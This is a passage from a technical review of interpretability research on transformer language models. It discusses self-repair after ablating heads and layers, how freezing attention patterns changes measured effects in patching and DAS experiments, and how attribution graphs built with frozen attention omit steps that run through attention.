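where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the base run. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was tightest for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance.

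The compensation has two sources. Some later attention layers contribute more, as layer 20 did. Late MLPs also tend to lower the logit of the top answer, and they lower it less if an attention layer that promoted it is missing. McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour erasure. It works like copy suppression, except that an MLP has no attention pattern to change.

The main source of compensation depends on which layer is ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in attention layers contributed more than changes in MLPs. For ablations at layer 22, the MLPs' response predicted the compensation better than the attention layers' response did, and at layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs. Freezing attention patterns after an ablation at layer 23 would therefore leave most of the compensation in place.

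Wang and colleagues had suggested early on that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. These results also count against that explanation, because the Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though its training did not use dropout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic edit, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on The Pile, a large collection of training text. Their models included GPT-2, several sizes of Pythia and Llama-7B, and they used a million tokens for the smaller ones. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

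self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE_head

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE_head is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it more than made up for the ablated head, so the model did better without that head. A negative self-repair value for a helpful head means that later components did worse after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

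They split the total into three parts:

self-repair = Σ ΔDE(later heads) + Σ ΔDE(later MLPs) + normalisation

They obtained the normalisation term by subtracting the other two from the total.

#### Repair by the final normalisation

In Pythia, the attention heads and MLP of a layer run side by side, so a head in the last layer has no heads or MLPs after it. Ablating such heads still produced self-repair. The only component left to respond was the final normalisation. If the ablation changes its scale from S to S′, the logit changes by

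Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE_head

For instance, if the correct logit is 10, a head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda measured how often the scale shrinks when head 11.2 of Pythia-160M is ablated, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Their explanation is that a head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter.

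Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They calculated this share separately for each token and limited it to between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were often extreme. Later they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if total repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation restores 30%, then normalisation accounts for half of the repair. They treat the number as a rough indication.

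#### Repair by MLP neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons. If a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron lowers it by 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit then falls by 0.3 instead of 1, so the measured self-repair is 0.7.

A few neurons often do much of this repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 of Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

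### What frozen patterns leave in place

Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation by freezing the outputs of all later components, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen. Because they didn't freeze attention patterns alone, their term for later heads combines shifts in attention with changes in what the heads copy.

| Route of repair | With later patterns frozen |
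|---|---|
| Negative heads attend less to the predicted token | Blocked |
| Backup heads attend more to the correct token | Blocked |
| Later heads copy altered values | Open |
| Later MLP neurons erase less | Open |
| The final normalisation divides by a smaller scale | Open |

Freezing attention patterns may change how much repair occurs through the routes that remain open, because the components on them receive different inputs. Suppose an ablated head contributed 3 to the logit difference. With recomputed patterns, later heads restore 1.5, and MLPs then restore 40% of the remaining loss, or 0.6. The total repair is 2.1, leaving a drop of 0.9. With frozen patterns, the later heads restore nothing, so the MLPs restore 40% of the full loss of 3, or 1.2, leaving a drop of 1.8.

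Freezing attention lowered the repair by 0.9, or 43% of the total, even though the heads' own contributions changed by 1.5, or 71%. The smaller figure measures how much worse the output would be if attention couldn't adjust. The larger one shows which components produced the repair when everything was free to respond. A study that reports "repair through attention" should state which it means.

### A response to a graded edit

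Ablation studies either keep a component or remove it, which makes it hard to distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a component that always responds to the missing signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varies the damage gradually and argues that self-repair comes from an opposition already present in the intact model, which an ablation merely releases.

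Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed attribute and tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. These neurons form the core. They set each core neuron's activation to

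a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ

where m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the present one. At a dose of λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0, it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other statement.

At every dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the other statement, under the corresponding edit to the core, and recorded how far the margin between "true" and "false" fell. They found that the contribution E of a component r is approximately

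E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

The slope γ measures how the component's contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with a positive slope passes the signal on, while one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. Removing the signal takes λ from 1 to 0 and changes the contribution by −γ, which is positive for a counterweight, so its response would count as repair in an ablation study.

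For example, neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen has a fitted slope of −1.16 and an intercept of −1.79. It lowers the margin for the correct answer by 2.95 in a normal run, but by only 1.79 once the core's signal is gone. The model appears to have repaired 1.16 of the damage, although the neuron still lowers the margin.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, each either a single MLP neuron or a single output direction of a head or MLP. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. The ratio is weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

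They fitted each line to three doses and then tested it at λ = ½ and λ = −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. Interpolating between the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, so the true response is slightly curved. Beyond λ = −1 it levels off. Within the normal range of activations, the response appears smooth and nearly straight, with no sign of a threshold at which repair switches on.

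#### The same test on the IOI circuit

For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and used 300 pairs of IOI sentences with the two names swapped. Ten heads of the known circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where the edit can affect them. Seven followed the straight-line rule.

| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
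| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

All seven heads are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as copy suppression would predict. Among the backup heads, 11.2 and 10.2 respond most, while 10.1 and 10.10 hardly respond, which agrees with their interaction scores. This agreement is useful because the two studies measured the heads' dependence on the name movers differently.

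Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too close to zero to detect. The response of 11.10 was curved, apparently because it depends on 10.7 as well as on the name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the output of 10.7 by adding it to the core, the response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled.

The count of seven depends on the method. With a different reference run, which Ahmad and colleagues also used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes. When they left the normal dose out of the fit, two of the reachable heads lost significance, and head 8.10 seemed to have a slope even though it comes before the name movers and can't respond to them. The finding that head 10.7 dominates is firmer than the exact count.

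#### Was the opposition already there?

Head 10.7 clearly opposes the correct answer before the ablation, since it already suppresses "Mary" in the intact model. "Opposition" is a less natural word for a backup head that contributes slightly to the correct answer in a normal run and more after the ablation. Even before the ablation, such a head is sensitive to the name movers, whose output reduces its attention to "Mary".

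An experiment by Rushing and Nanda supports this reading. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying names too. Both groups of heads seem able to do the same job, and normally the earlier group does it and removes the cue for the later one. Rushing and Nanda link this to the idea that each layer refines the model's prediction of the next token. They also note that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this idea as a general rule.

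Components often oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts the strength of this correction to the size of the previous layer's contribution. However, GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

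Ahmad and colleagues allow for another kind of repair, in which a component could be unaffected by the core in normal runs and respond only once an ablation has moved the model outside its usual range. Their experiments don't rule this out for other tasks or components.

The graded edit also helps explain why self-repair looks noisy. Every ablation sets the core to some dose, but the dose depends on the prompt. Mean ablation of the name movers gives a median dose close to 0, but on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in which the straight-line rule holds. The dose varies even more under resample ablation with replacements from the same task, because a replacement with the same answer barely changes the core's signal, while one with the opposite answer reverses it.

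#### Whether attention patterns were isolated

Ahmad and colleagues recompute everything after each edit, and their IOI experiments include no run with frozen patterns. In their analysis of normalisation, they leave open whether the later components' own activations change or whether the model uses those components' outputs differently afterwards. They do show that normalisation plays a small part in their setting, where it could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate, because swapping one ordinary activation for another doesn't reduce the norm of the residual stream the way deleting a head often does.

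The best evidence that attention is involved comes from the weights of the ten IOI heads. Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly the name movers' output aligns with each later head's query, key and value weights. Alignment with the query weights had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the slope. The correlations for keys and values were −0.25 and −0.26, neither distinguishable from zero. This suggests that self-repair works through attention patterns, though a correlation across ten heads can't establish it.

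There is no comparable evidence for the true-or-false task. The alignment measure for that task covers only direct readings of the core's output and misses any influence through attention patterns. Of the 68 directions with reliable slopes, 49 are MLP neurons, which have no attention patterns.

A linear response doesn't settle the question either, because the softmax, though nonlinear, can look almost linear over a limited range. In the toy backup head described earlier, raising g from 0 to 0.5 gives an output of 0.98, where a straight line would give 0.92.

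### Did the repair run through attention?

Suppose a researcher ablates the name movers, freezes only the attention patterns of all later heads, and finds that the repair has vanished. This shows that the repair needed at least one later pattern to change. The same result from freezing whole head outputs wouldn't show this, because the heads could have repaired the loss by copying altered values.

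The value path's possible contribution depends on where the edit was made. The name movers, like the S-inhibition heads, act at the last token, so removing them there leaves the values at "Mary" and "John" unchanged. A later head's output at the last token can then change only through its attention or through the altered value at that token. If the head gives that token an attention weight of 0.02, it copies only 2% of the altered value. So if a backup head copies more of "Mary" after such an edit, it must be attending to "Mary" more, and this can be inferred without a frozen run.

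The same reasoning applies to attention layer 20 in McGrath and colleagues' example, since they also edited only the last token. The layer could copy additional information from earlier tokens only if its patterns changed. McGrath and colleagues didn't measure how much of the layer's increase came from earlier tokens and how much from the last token.

Ablating a head at every position gives later heads more ways to compensate, because it also changes the residual stream at earlier tokens, and therefore the keys and values that later heads read there. A later head could copy more useful content from "Mary" without changing how much it attends to it. Rushing and Nanda appear to have replaced each head's output across the whole text, so some of the repair they found in later heads could have come through changed values.

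Freezing patterns can remove the repair without identifying the component that writes it to the logits. A head in layer 10 might shift its attention and change the input to an MLP neuron in layer 11, so that the neuron erases less. Freezing the head's pattern would then remove the neuron's response too. Repair could also depend on a changed value and a changed pattern together, in which case freezing either one would remove it.

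The total can also be zero because changes cancel. With frozen patterns, the normalisation might restore 0.5 while an MLP loses 0.5 because it receives an unusual input. The formula would then give zero self-repair, although two components had responded. Listing the change in each later component's direct effect, as McDougall and colleagues did for heads, would reveal the cancellation.

None of these studies reports measuring the same repair both with later attention patterns recomputed and with them frozen. On the IOI task, a researcher could make this comparison in a few runs by ablating the three name movers at the last token, first with everything recomputed and then with the patterns in layers 10 and 11 frozen from the base run. If changed attention explains most of the repair, the 5% drop in the first run should become much larger in the second. A third run with the normalisation scale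 also frozen would show how much of the remaining repair comes from the scale. Most of the repair still left would have to come from MLPs.

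## Experiments that measure effects with attention frozen and free

Elhage and colleagues turned their thought experiment about frozen attention patterns into a measurement. They wanted to know how much the predictions of a two-layer transformer without MLPs depend on what they call virtual attention heads. A virtual attention head is a pair of heads in which content passes from a first-layer head into the values of a second-layer head. With 12 heads in each layer there are 144 pairs, so together they could matter even if each one contributes almost nothing.

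### Paths through zero, one and two heads

A researcher can't delete a virtual head by zeroing an activation, because no single activation holds only that pair's contribution. Elhage and colleagues instead run the model several times:

1. In run 1, they run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. In run 2, they force the saved patterns. They save each head's output but add zeros to the residual stream in its place, so only the embedding reaches the logits.
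3. In run 3, they force the saved patterns again. They save each head's new output but add the output from run 2, which the head computed from the embedding alone.
4. In run 4, they do the same with the outputs from run 3.

Let x stand for the embeddings at all positions, U for the unembedding, and H₁ and H₂ for the combined action of the heads in each layer. With frozen patterns, and leaving aside layer normalisation, H₁ and H₂ are linear, and the logits are

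run 2: U·x

run 3: U·(x + H₁x + H₂x)

run 4: U·(x + H₁x + H₂x + H₂H₁x)

The fall in loss from run 2 to run 3 measures the contribution of paths through one head, and the fall from run 3 to run 4 measures the added contribution of the virtual heads. Run 4 reproduces the original predictions in a two-layer model, but deeper models need more runs to do so.

The virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues split the one-head paths by layer and found that the heads in the second layer were the ones worth studying.

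The second layer still depends on the first. In run 2, the second-layer heads read only embeddings, but they use attention patterns from run 1, when the first layer's output was in the stream. Some of them are induction heads, whose keys depend on a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. The frozen patterns preserve that dependence, so the measured effect of the one-head paths includes its benefit. If each run had recomputed its patterns, the induction heads would have attended to the wrong tokens in run 2, and run 3 would have reused their poor outputs. The improvement from run 3 to run 4 would then have included the first layer's effect on the keys.

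Elhage and colleagues say that their result concerns only the value path. They suggest that variants of the procedure could isolate the query or key path.

### Ablating a head but keeping its effect on attention

Olsson and colleagues applied the same idea to single heads. They studied how induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Early in training, this difference rises abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when computed with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, and induction heads form in the same period.

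Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in 12 small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLPs, and evaluated each ablation on 10,000 examples. Their main results use pattern-preserving ablation, and an appendix reports full ablation. With patterns preserved, almost all in-context learning in the small models without MLPs seemed to come from induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased the measured in-context learning. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text, so a model relies more on the earlier text when ablation damages its general knowledge.

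Previous token heads are an exception, because pattern-preserving ablation hides their main function. For example, a text might contain the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and later a second "Durs". At "ley", the previous token head writes the information that the preceding token was "Durs". When the model reads the second "Durs", the induction head uses that information to find "ley".

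Fully ablating the previous token head removes the mark, so the induction head no longer attends to "ley" and the prediction fails. A pattern-preserving ablation also removes the mark, but the induction head still attends to "ley" because its pattern comes from the base run, and it can still copy the token's own embedding. The only loss is whatever the induction head would have copied from the mark itself, which is probably little, given how weak the virtual heads were in the two-layer model.

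Freezing attention patterns instead of recomputing them can reverse a ranking of heads. Suppose three induction heads depend on one previous token head for their attention patterns, and each induction head raises the correct logit by 1. If patterns are recomputed, ablating the previous token head lowers the logit by 3, more than ablating any single induction head. If patterns are frozen, ablating the previous token head has almost no effect, while ablating an induction head still lowers the logit by 1. Anyone who claims that induction heads produce nearly all in-context learning is therefore attributing to them the contribution of earlier heads that direct their attention.

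Olsson and colleagues had a good reason to choose this ablation. In a model without MLPs, it subtracts exactly the terms that contain the head, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. They regard the evidence from models with MLPs as only suggestive, because ablating a head may push later neurons outside their usual range, or a neuron may work with either of two heads, so that ablating just one does no harm.

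Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested the patterns more directly in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. His group replaced the attention scores of single heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Forcing the previous token head to attend exactly one token back recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head had caused. Simple rules captured the induction head's pattern less fully. Attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens added another 10%.

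The importance of induction heads also depends on the definition of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) measures accuracy on tasks whose prompts contain a few solved examples. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating induction heads lowered this accuracy only slightly more than ablating random heads did. Ablating "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, lowered it much more. Olsson and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text in far smaller models, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the effects of freezing attention patterns.

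### Whole states and learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare frozen and recomputed attention on a much larger scale. They patch the residual stream at one token and one layer, which they call a site, and leave the heads intact. Each test uses a base prompt and a source prompt with different answers. The metric is the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. They report effects as multiples of T, the change in this metric when they replace the whole base prompt with the source prompt.

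Let h be the state at the site in the base run and Δ the difference between the source state and the base state. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare two patches:

whole state: h → h + Δ

one direction: h → h + (d·Δ)d

The second patch changes only the state's component along a unit vector d. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns d by gradient descent. In its usual form, it trains one direction for all prompt pairs to maximize the probability of the source answer in the patched run.

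The experiments covered 78 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, factual recall and IOI, in six models with 124 million to about 1 billion parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the last token of each sentence region at every second layer, which gave 18,221 sites that the change in the prompt could reach. At 16,489 of them, the DAS direction moved the answer significantly further than the whole state did, by a median of 0.14 T.

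Patching part of the state can have a larger effect than patching all of it, because patching the rest may have the opposite effect. Let w be the gradient of the metric with respect to the state, Δ the change in the state, and d a unit vector. To a first approximation, patching the whole state has an effect of w·Δ, and patching along d has an effect of (w·d)(d·Δ). For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect of any direction is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), which exceeds w·Δ unless w and Δ point in the same direction.

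The same formulas show why freezing attention can affect the two patches so differently. The gradient is the sum of a part that remains when later patterns are frozen and a part that acts through those patterns. Suppose Δ = (1, 0), the frozen part is (0.9, 0) and the attention part is (0.1, 2). The prompts don't change the second coordinate, but later heads would attend elsewhere if it changed. The whole-state patch has an effect of 1, or 0.9 with attention frozen. Patching the best single direction, which lies between the gradient and Δ, has an effect of 1.62, but only 0.65 with attention frozen. Freezing removes 10% of the first effect and 60% of the second, although both patches act on the same site in the same model.

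### The sums over all sites

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran every patch twice, once with attention free and once with the patterns of all later heads frozen at their values from the base run. Every row of the table except the last gives sums over the 18,221 sites.

| Effect | Share that freezing removes |
|---|---|
| Whole-state patch | 0.10 |
| DAS direction | 0.39 |
| Excess of the DAS direction over the whole state | 0.58 |
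| DAS direction, only at sites where the whole state has no significant positive effect | 0.75 |

If the excess with attention frozen is the difference between the two frozen effects, the first three shares imply that the summed whole-state effect is about 40% of the summed DAS effect. Of every 100 units of DAS effect, about 40 then match the whole-state patch and 60 are excess. Freezing attention removes about 4 of the 40 and 35 of the 60.

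Most of the excess that runs through attention depends on the last position, where the model produces its answer. Freezing attention at only that position removes 0.43 of the excess, compared with 0.58 for freezing it at all positions.

In the first row, 0.90 of the whole-state effect remains when patterns are frozen, but this doesn't show that freezing is harmless, because a sum can hide large changes at individual sites. If ten sites each have an effect of 1, and freezing removes the whole effect at one site and none at the other nine, the sum still keeps 0.90 of its value. Increases at some sites can also cancel decreases at others. Depth matters too, because a site in a late layer has few attention patterns after it and the final state has none, so freezing leaves most or all of the effect at these sites.

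The 0.90 figure also applies only to whole-state patches, which replace everything the model has stored at a token, including content that later heads copy through their values. Patching the output of an S-inhibition head, by contrast, would lose most of its effect under frozen patterns. The figure therefore can't predict how much of a head ablation's effect would remain with patterns frozen, and it doesn't measure self-repair after the ablation.

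The surviving 0.90 does not all pass through values, because the routes through MLPs and directly to the logits also stay open. The removed 0.10 includes any interaction between patterns and values.

### One sentence, site by site

The results for single sites vary far more than the sums suggest. Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example, run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, is the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt reverses the sentiment by changing the adjective and the verb, and the metric compares "terrible" with "great". The table gives effects as multiples of T, averaged over 100 pairs from the same template. Its last row comes from a second template, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

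For the whole state, the table uses a stricter reference than the effect of patching the site alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other region in the same layer, measured how much the site added, and kept whichever effect was larger on the training pairs.

| Site | Whole state | DAS, attention free | DAS, attention frozen | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 3% |
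| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 88% |
| Last word, final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 12% |

Freezing attention reduces the effect of the DAS direction at "cherished" in layer 10 from 0.86 to 0.09, about the same as the effect of the whole state. The larger effect seems to show that the verb carries most of the sentiment at that layer, but the patch works largely by making later heads attend more from the last word to the verb. In one training run, almost all of the effect came from the 50 pairs whose source review is negative. On the other 50, the direction lowered the attention to the verb and moved the answer by only 0.03 T. The softmax probably causes this asymmetry, because a small attention weight can rise a lot but barely fall.

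Freezing attention changes nothing at the final state of the last word, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Even so, the DAS direction has almost three times the effect of the whole state there. This excess comes entirely from the angle between the gradient and the change in the state. A learned effect can therefore remain when attention is frozen and still be far larger than the effect of the whole state. This also happens inside the network, in the "very" row, where the DAS direction keeps 88% of its effect when attention is frozen and the whole state has no effect.

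Freezing can also change where a study locates a computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied every layer of Pythia-1b on a grammar task in which the sentence's first word, "No" or "The", determines whether "ever" can follow. Whole-state patching has its largest effect at the first word up to layer 3, then at later words, and at the main verb from layer 9 onwards. The best DAS site remains the first word up to layer 8. From layer 6, patching the DAS direction there has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T, while patching the whole state has an effect of at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. A researcher who looked only at the DAS results with attention free would conclude that the first word matters for several layers longer than it does.

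### How a patch can raise attention to its own site

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a result that explains how a learned direction can attract attention when the whole state doesn't. It concerns a head at the last position in the first block that reads the patched site. Let a be the gradient of the head's attention score for the site with respect to the state there. To first order,

whole-state patch: change in score = a·Δ

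patch along d: change in score = (a·d)(d·Δ), at most ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|)

If the head reads none of the difference between the prompts, a·Δ is zero and patching the whole state leaves its attention unchanged. Patching only along a direction halfway between a and Δ can still raise the score by ½|a||Δ|, because it turns part of that difference into a change along a, the direction the head reads.

If the head originally gives the site a weight of α, raising the score by log(1/α) brings the weight to at least one half. For a weight of 0.01, that is a rise of 4.6. If |a||Δ| is 12, the best direction can raise the score by 6, which takes the weight from 0.01 to 0.80. The later head then copies whatever is stored at the site, even though the unpatched model would have ignored it on both prompts.

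The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't predict well where it will. In the movie review, no head's attention rose by more than 0.02 in the first block after the patched verb, and the example Tanyel and Ayvaz highlight is a head one block later. Across the other tasks except IOI, the largest rise came in the first block at 36% to 66% of the sites before the last position, depending on the model. A predictor based on the formula also did no better than simple ones, such as the size of the change in the state, at ranking sites by how much of the learned effect ran through attention.

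### Differences between tasks and training objectives

The role of attention varies greatly between tasks. Depending on the model, freezing attention removed a median of 57% to 72% of the DAS effect on tasks about "ever" and on filler-gap tasks, in which a word such as "what" stands for something missing later in the sentence. The median reduction was only 16% to 26% on subject-verb agreement and 19% to 30% on the remaining tasks.

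Model size seems to matter less, at least on the three grammar tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz also ran in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In these models, 61% to 71% of the DAS effect beyond what the whole state produces ran through attention, compared with 57% to 72% in the small ones. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks per large model.

The shares also depend on how they are calculated. Tanyel and Ayvaz estimate in two ways the share of the excess that runs through attention over all tasks in the small models, with the excess now measured against the stricter whole-state reference. Assuming that freezing removes the same fraction of the excess as of the DAS effect at each site gives 47% to 56%. Comparing the excess before and after freezing, with the reference kept fixed, gives 56% to 66%.

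The training objective matters because DAS normally rewards any increase in the probability of the source answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained directions using a squared-error loss with a target effect. When the target was T at every site, the directions still exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09 T, and about 55% of their excess over the stricter reference came through attention. When the target was the site's whole-state effect, the results stayed close to it. So the attention route appears under either loss when directions are trained to produce a larger effect than the whole state has at that site.

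Directions with large effects can also be found without training. Outside IOI, patching along the average difference between the two classes of prompt gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times, as expected from the formula for the largest effect.

### Sentiment directions and steering vectors

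Tanyel and Ayvaz took the idea of freezing attention partly from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges et al., 2023), which looks for a single direction in the residual stream that represents whether a text is positive or negative. Tigges and colleagues trained a DAS direction on a few simple examples, then patched it between real movie reviews of opposite sentiment. Patching at a single layer flipped the model's answer 53.5% of the time. Freezing attention during such a patch tests how much of the effect remains when later heads can't change where they attend.

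Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b restored 109.8% of the logit difference. Patching the whole state at every position restores exactly 100%, because the rest of the network then receives the same input as in the source run. This holds only if the model recomputes its attention. If the patterns were frozen from the base run, later heads would read source content but attend as they did on the base prompt, and any gap from 100% would measure how much those patterns matter.

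When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they obtained 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval includes 100%, so the result for this model is compatible with no excess. Results for the other six models ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%.

Researchers also change a model's behaviour by adding steering vectors to its residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work from 2026 that found these vectors act mostly through attention values.

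## Attribution graphs built with frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention to calculate how the parts of a model influence one another on a given prompt, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz froze it to find out how much of an effect ran through it. Ameisen and colleagues draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly learned features and whose edges are the influences between them. Constant attention patterns make these influences exact and additive. However, the graph then can't show why a head attended where it did, and on some prompts determining where to attend is the main step in the computation.

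### Replacing the MLPs

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a graph of neurons is hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many features have a meaning people can name. One might respond to the word "digital", and another might promote a particular output token.

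They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token. When this transcoder replaced the MLPs and attention was computed as usual, the model's top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

A local replacement model allows closer study of a single prompt. It adds the transcoder's error at each layer and token back in as a constant, and holds attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt. All its activations and logits then match the original model's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

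### What an edge measures

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the transcoder's errors and the likeliest output tokens. Suppose that feature s has activation a_s at token p and writes the vector d_s, and that feature t reads the residual stream at a later token q with the vector e_t. If a single attention layer lies between them, the edge is

edge(s → t) = a_s · Σₕ Aₕ(q, p) · (d_s W_OV,ₕ e_t)

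up to the constant normalisation scale. The sum runs over heads, Aₕ(q, p) is the weight that head h gives to token p on this prompt, and the last factor is the head's value path from s to t. For example, if s has an activation of 3 and two heads attend to it with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and their value paths are 0.8 and 2, the edge is 3 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.8.

Over several layers, the influence can pass through a chain of heads or stay in the residual stream for part of the way. The full formula multiplies the pattern weights and value matrices along each route and adds up the products. Ameisen and colleagues compute this sum with one backward pass per target node, treating the patterns, normalisation scales and MLP outputs as constants. The edge excludes routes through other features because the graph shows them as several edges in a row.

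Constant attention patterns provide the linearity that lets the edges into a feature add up to its input. Each edge measures a contribution to that input, unlike an edge score from path patching, which measures a change in the model's answer. An edge in the graph also applies only to one prompt, because the heads may attend to different tokens on another.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

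### The step that the graph omits

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has direct edges from features at the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". The model presumably attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it, which is how an induction head works. But the first "Aunt" acts through the head's keys and the second through its queries, and the graph has no edges for either effect.

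The omission matters more for a multiple-choice question. When Haiku must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the graph traces the answer to features at the tokens of option B but doesn't show how the model selected 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these features mattered, but the rest of their explanation was conjecture.

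Readers can also mistake a missing or weak edge for evidence that a word is unimportant. The 18-layer model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and in the graph the word "National" has hardly any influence on this completion. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. If they are right, the word matters despite its weak edges.

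Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention is not the main step, and they report many other prompts on which the graphs are "essentially useless". Their published examples therefore can't show how often freezing attention is harmless.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

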